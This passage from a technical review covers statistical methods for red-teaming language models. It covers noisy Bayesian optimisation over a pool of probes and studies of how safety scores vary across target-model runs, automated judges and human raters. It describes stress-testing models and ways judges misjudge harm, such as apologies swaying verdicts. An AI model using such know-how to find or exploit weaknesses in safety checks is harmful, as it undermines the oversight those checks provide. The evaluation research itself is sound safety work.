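A fixed pool of probes creates a more serious difficulty. Letham and colleagues warn that noisy expected improvement is unsuitable for discrete problems because it gives no value to repeating a run. In a continuous space, the search can check a promising point by running others very close to it. A red team can do this only if the pool contains close variants of its best probes and those variants have similar true scores. With 5,000 probes and 200 runs, the rule will never run out of new probes, but the team may have only one score for the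 probe it wants to report. Saving part of the budget for repeats at the end would solve this.

### Two experiments at Facebook

Letham and colleagues also used noisy expected improvement on two live systems. The first ranked content, and six settings controlled which items reached the ranking model. The team had to raise one performance measure without letting another fall below a limit, and the two tended to move in opposite directions. They tested 31 evenly spread configurations, then three chosen by noisy expected improvement. One of those three satisfied the limit and had a better predicted result than the existing system and all 31 earlier configurations.

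The second experiment tuned seven compiler settings on Facebook's web servers to reduce processor time without using more memory. Each test took several hours, and the team usually ran about three at once. After 30 evenly spread configurations, the rule chose 70 more, nearly all of which reduced processor time. The median probability of meeting the memory limit rose from 0.77 for the first 30 to 0.89 for the next 70. The best result came from test 83, and Facebook added the new settings to the public version of the software.

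These experiments are good evidence that the method works outside simulations, with real noise. But the team did not know the true optimum, so it could not estimate regret. It also did not run a parallel search with the plug-in rule, so the experiments provide no evidence that a simpler rule would have done worse.

### The knowledge gradient gains more when evaluations are noisy

Wu and Frazier compared their batch version of the knowledge gradient with two versions of expected improvement and two rules based on the posterior mean plus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. Without noise, the knowledge gradient was clearly better on three of the four test functions and slightly behind the best competitor on Branin. With noise, it was at least competitive on all four, and its advantage was larger. The programs had to estimate the noise variance from the data, which makes this test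 more realistic than the one by Letham and colleagues, who gave every method the true value.

Wu and Frazier also tuned four settings of a program that recognises handwritten digits. They measured each configuration's error on 1,000 random test images instead of the full 10,000, so the noise came from sampling real data. Over 20 repeats, the knowledge gradient beat both versions of expected improvement. Its final error was close to its error with the full test set.

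This result supports valuing a run by how much it improves the final recommendation. It supports generalised expected improvement only indirectly, because Wu and Frazier let the search recommend a point it had not tested. The two rules can differ considerably in a large pool, as the example of D's 300 neighbours showed.

### Log-scale rules in current software

Recent software often calculates the logarithm of expected improvement, because expected improvement becomes extremely small when a prediction is far below the incumbent. At 40 standard deviations below, it is about $10^{-351}$ times the standard deviation, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. A program that searches a continuous space by following the slope of the acquisition function then has nothing to follow. *Bayesian Optimization of Genetic Algorithm Hyperparameters in a Multi-Fidelity Framework* (2026), which compares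 four acquisition functions for designing materials, says that the logarithm often makes this search more reliable.

Taking the logarithm of expected improvement does not change which probe has the highest value, so a team that calculates it for all 5,000 probes will choose the same one with either version, unless rounding has turned every value into zero. The log-scale version is a safe default, but it doesn't correct for noise.

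*Choosing a Suitable Acquisition Function for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares four acquisition rules on the Hartmann function at noise levels of 5% and 20%. Two are log-scale versions of ordinary and noisy expected improvement. The other two add a multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the posterior mean, and one of them chooses its batch by an older, serial method. At 20% noise, all four rules located the optimum much less accurately, and the one using the serial method did clearly worst. The other three responded to noise in much the same way, and the version of expected improvement designed for noise had no visible advantage over the ordinary one.

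This result is less favourable to noise-tolerant rules than those of the earlier studies. Letham and colleagues, Wu and Frazier, and Zhou and colleagues each tested rules they had proposed, and each group found its own rule to be the best or close to it. The two comparisons of mostly existing rules, from 2013 and 2025, found no rule that was consistently best. *Bayesian Optimization for Intrinsically Noisy Response Surfaces* (2025) also starts from the view that no acquisition function has proved best on every problem.

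Software also differs in what it assumes about the noise. *Kriging-Based Optimization for Computer Experiments*, the manual for the R package DiceOptim by Picheny, Ginsbourger and Roustant, gives an example with a known noise variance. Zhou and colleagues used BoTorch, an open-source library whose noisy expected improvement averaged over 20 plausible sets of true scores by default. A small number of sets can work well. On one two-dimensional function, Letham and colleagues located the point with the highest noisy expected improvement as accurately with 16 evenly spread sets as with 50 ordinary random ones.

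### Choosing the best prediction can beat expected improvement

To test whether expected improvement is worth using, Frederik Rehbach and colleagues (2020) compared it with always running the candidate that has the best predicted value. On a standard set of noise-free test functions, the simpler rule did better on most problems with five or more dimensions. They attribute this to exploration becoming less useful as the number of dimensions grows, since a limited number of evaluations cannot cover the space.

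This finding may not carry over to red-teaming, even though text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, because it comes from experiments without noise. When scores are exact, repeating a probe adds no information, so the search has to move on to a new one. In the noisy four-probe example, A has the highest posterior mean, at 0.396, so the simpler rule would run A again. If A's true score is 0.40, its estimate will settle near that value, and the search may run A for the rest of the budget without ever trying D. Excluding tested probes would prevent this, but then the team could not recheck a score that might be high by chance.

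Le Riche and Picheny (2021) point out in *Revisiting Bayesian Optimization in the light of the COCO benchmark* that researchers seldom compare Bayesian optimisation with very different methods. A red team that runs its own trial should include at least random sampling as a comparison.

### When the choice of rule matters

Letham and colleagues conclude that the plug-in rule can work well if measurement error is small compared with the differences between candidates. Wang and colleagues' results agree, provided that the incumbent is a posterior mean once noise is noticeable. A small amount of noise therefore requires a better incumbent, but not necessarily a new rule.

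Heavy noise can hide the differences between the methods. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (2026) tested five common acquisition functions on Branin and other functions. Regret on Branin levelled off at a noticeably higher value for all five when the noise standard deviation rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Zhou and colleagues expect the differences between rules to become negligible when observations are extremely noisy.

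A short calculation shows when a budget reaches that point. Suppose two unrelated probes differ in true score by $\Delta$, and each run has a noise standard deviation of $\lambda$. For a 95% chance that the more harmful probe has the higher average, the team must run each one about

$$5.4\,\frac{\lambda^2}{\Delta^2}$$

times. With noise of 0.2, a difference of 0.2 takes 6 runs of each probe, a difference of 0.1 takes 22, and a difference of 0.05 takes 87. Separating the last pair would use 174 of the team's 200 runs, whichever acquisition function it used. The mistake would cost little in that case, since choosing the wrong probe gives a regret of only 0.05.

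Noise is more harmful when it is large compared with the spread of true scores across the whole pool. If the noise standard deviation were 1 and the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the team would need 25 runs of one probe to learn as much as one run provides in the four-probe example, so the budget would cover eight probes at that precision. The surrogate can help by combining scores from similar probes, but the result would depend more on the kernel than on the acquisition function. The choice of rule should matter most between these extremes, where a few repeats can change which probe looks worst.

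### Noise made to fit the model

In nearly all these simulations, the researchers drew the noise independently from a normal distribution, as the surrogate assumes. Picheny and colleagues did this deliberately, to compare the rules rather than the models. Zhou and colleagues let the noise variance differ between runs but gave the surrogate the correct value for each run. No simulation included a judge that was stricter about some topics than others, or one that used a fixed scale on which most outputs score 0.

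In another test, Zhou and colleagues compressed three image-recognition networks and estimated each compressed network's error rate from only 20 to 50 random images. This test is the closest match to a yes-or-no safety judge. If the true rate is 30%, an estimate from 20 images has a standard deviation of about 0.10. The corrected rule did better than the plug-in rule over ten repeats of 300 runs. However, the published curves plot the best observation so far, which can improve through luck alone.

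The test functions also suit the surrogate, because most are smooth and have between two and six dimensions, while a probe's embedding may have 768. None of them behaves like a chatbot that answers one wording and refuses a close paraphrase. With such a chatbot, a high score from one run could be noise or a real jump in harm, and only repeating that exact probe can distinguish the two.

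## Measurements of how much safety scores vary

In nearly all those simulations, the noise was independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and the same variance for every probe. Real safety scores often violate these assumptions. Which ones they violate depends on whether the variation comes from the target model, an automated judge or human raters.

### The same probe, run again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A higher temperature makes the choice of words more random.) An automated judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. At a fixed temperature, the share of requests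 that received more than one label over five runs was:

| Temperature | Average | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Some randomness remained even at temperature 0, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors. Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text five times for only 17.6% of requests.

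Higher temperatures made the answers less consistent but not more harmful. The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1.0, and Larsen suspects this is because the answers were less coherent. A probe's true score can therefore change with the temperature, so a team should test at the setting its users will get.

Flip rates also depend on the number of runs. A probe that gets a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 23% chance of giving mixed results in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Even after 20 refusals in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 14%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on such rare failures, for which small samples are especially uninformative.

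For Llama, a single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, compared with 95.1% for three runs and 97.8% for ten. But Llama refused 83% of the time overall, which made most majority labels easy to match. The majority label also doesn't distinguish a request that gets a harmful answer on 40% of runs from one that never does. Finding the worst probe requires the rate itself, and ten runs estimate a rate of 50% with a standard error of 16 percentage points.

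Safety scores badly violate the assumption of constant variance. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs received the same label. 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. In all four models, requests with higher compliance rates tended to be less stable.

Part of this pattern follows from scoring answers as yes or no. If a probe gets a harmful answer with probability $p$, a single score has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 when $p$ is 5% and 0.25 when it is 50%. The variance is therefore about five times as large for the probes a red team most wants to measure. The errors are also not Gaussian. When $p$ is 5%, the error is −0.05 in 95% of runs and +0.95 in the rest. Independence is more plausible, because there is no obvious reason for errors in separate runs with new random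 seeds to fall in the same direction.

The choice of scale also affects the noise. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests received more than one of the three labels over the 20 runs. Counting partial answers as harmful lowered this to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Larsen did not test larger models, which could be more or less stable.

Published attack success rates can also vary because different teams write different probes. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave an automated attacker 45 versions of real red-teaming instructions and collected 22,500 attacks. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. This comparison is observational, since the versions with examples also differed in other ways. The difference is between pools of probes,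 not noise in any one probe's score, so replication would not remove it.

### The same output, judged again by a program

Some of Larsen's flips came from the judge. When Llama gave two identical answers to a request, the judge labelled them differently 0.44% of the time, compared with 3.61% for Qwen 2.5. Judge noise measured on one target model may therefore be a poor estimate of judge noise on another.

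Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found much more inconsistency when two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses. Each judge compared the same pair 50 times for each of 29 questions, with the order of the responses randomised. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. But the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because a minority of questions produced most of the inconsistency. Each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions and was perfectly consistent on eight or more. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and didn't ask the judges to rate harm, so these averages probably overstate the noise in judging clear refusals. The differences between questions still contradict the assumption of constant variance.

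The same judges also scored responses separately from 1 to 10. One set averaged 9.3 with a standard deviation of 0.9. A Gaussian distribution with those values would put about 22% of scores above the maximum of 10. Harm scores for a well-behaved chatbot would cluster at the bottom of the scale instead.

A judge that rates consistently may still be strict or lenient, depending on its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six target models to each of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. A single judge model then rated these responses under 12 sets of instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The judge ran at temperature 0 to limit random variation.

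The measured rate of harmful responses from one target model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the role they gave the judge shifted the rate by as much as 20.1 percentage points. The rate for GPT-4.1 shifted by only 2.1 points. One group of wordings was generally stricter across the target models, so a team that uses one wording throughout gives its scores a shared error, which violates the assumption that errors are independent.

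The effect in Zhang's test was very uneven, so it would not cancel out as an equal shift in every score would. The harmful rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, enough to account for most of the overall movement. Depending on the wording, copyright probes in a mixed pool could look much worse than the others or about the same. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which wording was most accurate.

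### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when most outputs are safe. If two judges each flag 5% of outputs completely at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled among the outputs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two raters, using how often each rater assigns each label.

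Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, used alpha to compare six judge models. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about responses to two kinds of request. One kind asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. For the English responses, the results included:

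| Question to the judges | Advice and decisions: raw agreement | Alpha | Violence and similar: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it include warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |

The judges agreed well on whether responses to violent requests were refusals, but they had no common standard for safe advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the judges, rated most of the advice responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Asking it again would probably produce the same rating. The lack of a common standard matters for the medical chatbot because its worst failures are likely to look more like bad advice than like instructions for violence.

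Vishnubhotla and colleagues also reworded advice responses and tested whether each judge gave the same safety verdict. Alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. But some rewordings were more confident and others more cautious, which could justify a different verdict.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separated several sources of variation in one experiment. It used 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and varied the judge model, the wording of its instructions and its temperature, with repeated ratings at each setting. About 94% of verdicts were "safe". For the average score over all 141 responses, the largest sources of variance were:

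- differences in general strictness between judges, 43.8%
- differences between the responses themselves, 20.8%
- disagreement between judges about particular responses, 16.7%
- judges reacting differently to the same change in wording, 12.4%

Temperature made almost no difference, and random variation between repeated ratings contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many ratings. Repeating each rating eight times and using five wordings cut it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many ratings as one judge with one wording.

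A search for the worst probe needs to compare individual outputs, so the most important sources of variance differ from those for a benchmark average. If one judge rates everything, its general strictness largely cancels out, but its tendency to rate particular responses unusually high or low does not. In Messing's formula, averaging over 141 responses divides the variance from this tendency by 141 but leaves the variance from general strictness unchanged. For a single response, the variance from this tendency is therefore about 54 times as large as the variance from strictness ($141\times16.7/43.8$). Random variation between ratings also matters much more for a single response than for the benchmark's average.

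The variance of that random variation ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes (standard deviations of about 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges agreed with each other least on advice. The two studies used different responses, but together they suggest that a judge can give almost the same verdict on advice each time while disagreeing with other judges. If so, a team that estimated noise only by asking one judge the same question twice would be far too confident.

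### Automated judges against human labels

A probe's true score is defined as the long-run average of its noisy scores, and only human labels can show whether that average matches the real harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with human raters on 6,642 outputs from attacks on four open-weight models, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human raters considered 1,437 of them (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so 78% of the flags were false alarms. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges were on average slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

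This selection makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary outputs, because it excludes refusals that the first judge recognised. It also excludes harmful outputs that the first judge missed. But a search for high scores selects outputs in a similar way, because it keeps returning to the kinds that its judge flags. In one comparison of attack methods, a method that samples very many outputs had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

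Adding more judges did not solve the problem. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the two figures should have been about the same. On some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. These results contradict the assumptions that errors have zero mean and are independent when the aim is to measure real harm.

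Superficial features of a response may cause some of these shared mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment from *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) in which adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. However, the human annotators in *Safer or Luckier?* had training and a detailed rubric that the automated judges lacked, so part of any gap between their judgments could come from different instructions.

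Automated judges can also agree closely with people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a judge and a human annotator reached a kappa of 0.86 on whether responses were unsafe. The 185 responses were in English, Chinese or a mixture of languages, and the sample deliberately included extra unsafe ones. Because there was only one annotator, the kappa measures agreement with that person's standard. The contrast with *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that a judge's accuracy on one set of outputs is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. A red team should check its judge on outputs from its own search, particularly the highest-scoring ones.

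### The same output, rated by several people

Most safety evaluations collect too few human ratings per output to study disagreement in detail. The *DICES Dataset* (2023), an early attempt to change this, contains more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations from large and demographically varied groups of raters.

Some of the same researchers later created a similar dataset for AI-generated images, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?* They recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 prompt-image pairs. At least 20 people rated each pair on a five-point scale. The reliability between raters was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is probably lower than it would be for a typical set of images, because the researchers favoured pairs that had divided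 an earlier group of raters.

Differences between demographic groups were statistically clear but small. A Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, and a woman had a 55% probability of giving a higher score than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. Between any two age groups, the highest such probability was 50.3%. When raters judged how harmful other people would find an image, the probabilities for race and gender fell to 53% and 52%.

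Small differences can still change the verdict on a borderline output. Rastogi and colleagues simulated evaluations in which five people from one group, or five from everyone else, rated each image. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters would probably have passed. A team whose raters have similar backgrounds would therefore make related errors on related probes, measured against a broader population, and those errors would be neither independent nor zero on average.

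Experts trained in safety policy also differed from lay raters. They had flagged 24% of the 1,000 pairs and missed many examples of bias that the diverse group considered harmful. Part of this gap may come from the method of comparison, because Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each lay rater's two scores, for harm to themselves and harm to others, before finding the most common score. The researchers also had no demographic information about the experts, so they could not separate the effects of training and background.

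Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. A scale with fixed ends encourages this pattern, because an average of 0 requires every rating to be 0, while an average of 50 is possible even when raters disagree widely. Neither constant variance nor Gaussian errors describes such ratings well. However, the study collected ratings of prompts rather than model outputs, and it deliberately included many borderline cases.

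Personal characteristics, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained only 2.3% of the variation in the ratings. Allowing these characteristics to interact raised the figure to 6.9%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation came from differences between prompts, which limits how much any description of the raters could explain. Earlier work reviewed in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that moral values or individual rating habits predicted safety labels better than demographic groups did. Researchers still often use demographics because information about values and rating habits is difficult and expensive to collect.

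### How often people change their minds

A rater may also disagree with their own earlier answer, but researchers seldom check for this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a check.

In one test, 16 people labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and repeated the work two weeks later. When deciding whether a text was offensive, people gave the same answer both times for 74.4% of items, while two different people agreed on 68.3%. All the items had previously caused disagreement, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

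These two figures give a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of calling a given text offensive and answers independently each time. People then disagree with themselves 25.6% of the time and with someone else 31.7% of the time. About 81% of the disagreement between people ($25.6/31.7$) would therefore occur even if they all had the same probabilities, and the other 19% would reflect lasting differences. The 81% would be higher if people remembered some of their earlier answers. But the estimate counts genuine changes of mind as inconsistency, and 16 people are too few to make it precise.

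Raters seem to become less consistent as the gap between their ratings of the same item grows. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found this, one using gaps of a few minutes to a few days and the other using gaps of one week to one month. Fatigue, practice or a new understanding of the task could change a rater's standard. A participant interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said that people's understanding of what they are measuring changes as they work. If a rater becomes stricter over a week of red-teaming, they will score all the outputs from the end of the week as less safe than they would have earlier, so the errors will not be independent. Rerating a few early outputs at the end of the week would reveal the change.

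### Error or a difference in values

Raters can disagree because one of them has made an error, such as missing a dangerous dose. Careful raters may also disagree because they have different values, for example about whether a chatbot should discuss euthanasia. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed telling these cases apart by comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with each other. Disagreement between raters who each answer consistently would suggest different perspectives, while inconsistent answers from the same rater would suggest ambiguity or carelessness.

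Their experiment did not confirm this idea. Specialists labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the labels did not predict either kind of agreement. The specialists agreed poorly with each other (kappa was 0.26 for the offensive texts). Giving the same answer each time is also weak evidence of a difference in values, since a person who misunderstood the instructions may repeat the same wrong answer.

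Many evaluation methods treat all disagreement as variation to average out. Larsen and Yagubyan recommend combining repeated verdicts by majority vote, and Messing recommends averaging over several judges. Averaging has practical advantages for a red team. The search requires one number per probe, and an average over a clearly defined group of raters is less arbitrary than one person's opinion. If the raters' task is to apply a company's written policy, their personal disagreement with the policy counts as an error.

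Li et al. and Rastogi et al. object that averaging hides legitimate views, especially those of minorities. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that averaging can present a value judgement as a fact, and suggests that safety benchmarks may have the same problem. Its evidence comes from one dataset of hateful and offensive posts, with only three raters per post. The paper acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one rater misread the post.

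The objection is strongest when a team wants to know who might be harmed. Suppose every rater gives one probe a 5, while half give another probe a 10 and the other half a 0. Both have a true score of 5, so the average gives no basis for preferring either, even though the second may reveal a severe failure that only some people recognise. Averaging is easier to justify when ratings differ because of random slips, which carry no information about harm. A team can keep the individual ratings and decide beforehand whether to search for the highest overall average or the highest average within any one group.

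If the search uses the overall average, differences in raters' values also become noise. With five randomly chosen raters, the average for the second probe would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, even if every rater were careful and perfectly consistent. Asking the same five people again would not reduce this error.

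## Fitting the statistical model to bounded, uneven and shared rating errors

A red team can use the scores it already collects to replace the standard noise model with one that allows for unequal, non-Gaussian and shared errors. To correct a judge whose errors do not average to zero, it also needs outside evidence.

### Some probes are noisier than others

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is 0.50 per run when the failure probability $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.14 when $p$ is 0.02. Suppose 90% of the probes fail 2% of the time and the other 10% fail half the time. Software that fits one noise variance to all the probes would estimate a standard deviation of roughly 0.21. After five runs of a probe that fails half the time, the surrogate would treat the average as accurate to about 0.09, when its standard error is 0.22. Lucky results would therefore distort the search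 most on the probes the team most needs to measure.

The Gaussian process formulas can easily use a different noise variance for each probe, but finding those variances is harder. The team replaces $\lambda^2 I$ with a diagonal matrix with entries $r(x_i)/m_i$, where $r(x_i)$ is the noise variance of one run of probe $x_i$ and $m_i$ is the number of runs.

The team can run a probe several times and calculate the variance of its scores. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) traces this approach to work on simulations with random output. The estimate is poor when there are few runs. With Gaussian noise, a variance estimated from five runs is typically wrong by a factor of about two, and one from a single run by a factor of about nine. When scores are yes-or-no, a probe that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of giving five safe results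 in a row. Its estimated variance would then be zero, and the surrogate would treat its failure rate as known exactly.

Kristian Kersting and colleagues proposed a method in 2007 that shares information about noise between similar probes. It fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the scores and uses the gaps between scores and predictions to estimate the noise at each tested probe. A second Gaussian process predicts the noise at untested probes. It is fitted to the logarithms of the estimates, which guarantees that every predicted variance is positive. The method then refits the first process with the predicted noise levels and repeats these steps until the results stop changing much. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) also models the logarithm of the variance, but accounts for uncertainty in the noise estimates too.

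The second process also predicts the noise of untested probes, which generalised expected improvement requires to estimate how much one run would reveal. This prediction relies on similar probes having similar noise. Larsen's results give some support for that assumption, since most copyright requests were unstable and none of the self-harm requests were.

In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) tested the value of modelling unequal noise. They simulated 1,000 one-dimensional functions whose noise varied from place to place, and measured how accurately each method predicted the whole function from 200 runs. Choosing runs one at a time with a model of the varying noise gave the most accurate predictions. With a constant-noise model, choosing runs one at a time was not significantly better than spacing them evenly in advance. This suggests that a sequential search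 can lose much of its advantage if its noise model is wrong, although the test did not involve searching for a maximum.

A red team should check what its software does with the noise estimates. *Achieving Robustness to Aleatoric Uncertainty with Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation* (2019) uses Kersting's method in a search for inputs with a good average and low noise. This suits a manufacturer who wants a reliable process. In red-teaming, it would steer the search away from probes that usually get a refusal but sometimes a very dangerous answer.

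### Yes-or-no and graded scores

Even with the right variance, a Gaussian model misreads yes-or-no scores. Suppose a team expects an untested probe to fail 5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.097 for that rate. A beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown proportion, can represent this belief exactly. The results after one run are:

| Result of one run | Expected failure rate | Standard deviation, beta model | Standard deviation, Gaussian model |
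|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 24% | 0.174 | 0.087 |
| Safe | 4% | 0.080 | 0.087 |

Both models give the same expected rates. But the Gaussian variance formula doesn't use the scores, so it gives the same uncertainty whatever the scores are. After a harmful result, it makes the team twice as confident as it should be.

The Gaussian model also undervalues the search for rare failures. Suppose the best tested probe has an expected failure rate of 20% and is unrelated to the new one. Running the new probe has a 5% chance of producing a failure, which would raise its expected failure rate to 24%, so the expected gain from running it is $0.05\times0.04 = 0.002$. The Gaussian version of the generalised rule gives about 0.000003, because it treats a jump of that size as very unlikely.

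A beta distribution for each probe would fix these errors, but would not link similar probes. To keep the kernel, the team can give each probe a hidden value $g(x)$ that may be any number, use a Gaussian process for $g$, and convert it to a failure probability $p(x)=\Phi(g(x))$. A single run then has a Bernoulli likelihood, meaning that it is harmful with probability $p(x)$ and safe otherwise. For $s$ harmful results in $m$ independent runs, the likelihood is binomial:

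$$P(s\mid g)=\binom{m}{s}\,p(x)^s\,\big(1-p(x)\big)^{m-s}.$$

This model needs no separate noise variance, because the failure probability determines it.

The exact formulas for the posterior no longer apply with this likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, and the sum of two quadratics is quadratic, so a normal prior and normal errors give a normal posterior. The logarithm of $\Phi(g)$ is not quadratic, so software has to approximate the posterior, either by fitting a normal distribution near its peak or by drawing many plausible versions of $g$.

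The predicted failure rate is the average of $\Phi(g(x))$, which can differ greatly from $\Phi$ applied to the average of $g(x)$. If $g(x)$ has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted rate is 7.9%, although $\Phi(-2)$ is only 2.3%. A program that applies $\Phi$ to just the mean would underrate uncertain probes.

Generalised expected improvement still works, and its calculation becomes easier to follow because the next run has only two possible results. Let $M$ be the highest predicted failure rate among the tested probes, and let $M^+$ and $M^-$ be its values after a harmful and a safe run of $x$, with $x$ now counted as tested. If $\bar p$ is the predicted failure rate of $x$, the rule is

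$$\text{GEI}(x)=\bar p\,M^+ + (1-\bar p)\,M^- - M.$$

The team has to update the surrogate twice for each candidate, or 10,000 times for the whole pool. A scale from 0 to 10 would require 11 updates per candidate.

Graded scores need a model of how raters use the scale. Treating the scores as ordinary numbers assumes that the step from 0 to 1 represents as much harm as the step from 9 to 10. An ordinal model uses only the order of the grades and estimates the size of each step. One such model is the many-facet Rasch model, which researchers developed for exams and other tests that people mark. For a single question about harm, it is

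$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade }k)}{P(\text{grade }k-1)}=\theta-\alpha_j-\tau_k,$$

where $\theta$ is the harmfulness of the output, $\alpha_j$ is the leniency of rater $j$, and $\tau_k$ is how much it takes to move a rater from grade $k-1$ to grade $k$. In a search, a Gaussian process would supply the part of $\theta$ that depends on the probe. The average grade always rises with $\theta$, so the worst output is the same on both scales.

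The estimated thresholds $\tau_k$ can also reveal a badly designed scale, because they should rise from one grade to the next. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models answered ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments, mostly on five-point scales. The thresholds were out of order for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, even though the models agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758). Sachdeva and Boudol recommend merging neighbouring grades when this happens. A red team that uses an 11-point scale may find that its judges can reliably distinguish only three or four levels.

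### When comparing is easier than scoring

Some raters struggle to decide whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7 but can readily tell which of two answers is worse. Preference-based optimisation asks them only for such comparisons. Its usual model, which Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani combined with Gaussian processes in 2005, gives every probe a hidden harmfulness $g(x)$. The probability that an output from $x$ looks worse than one from $x'$ is

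$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(x)-g(x')}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random error in how harmful each output appears. As with yes-or-no scores, the software has to approximate the posterior.

The acquisition function now has to choose a pair of probes. One option is to pick the pair with the highest expected harmfulness for whichever probe is more harmful. When one member of the pair is the current leader, this gives the same ranking as the corrected expected improvement of Zhou and colleagues. With the predictions from the noisy four-probe example, this rule would select A and D.

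Comparisons cancel a rater's overall leniency, because it affects both outputs equally. But each comparison provides at most one bit of information, and Yagubyan's experiment showed that automated judges can be inconsistent when two responses are similar in quality. Comparisons also don't measure the absolute level of harm, so the search will find a "worst" answer even if every answer in the pool is harmless. The team therefore needs some ordinary ratings to judge whether that answer is dangerous.

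### Errors that one rater makes throughout

Suppose a probe's sampled outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, raters' leniency varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15, and other rating errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. A single rating then has an error of

$$\sqrt{0.20^2+0.15^2+0.10^2}=0.27.$$

If one person rates ten outputs from the probe, the standard error of the average is

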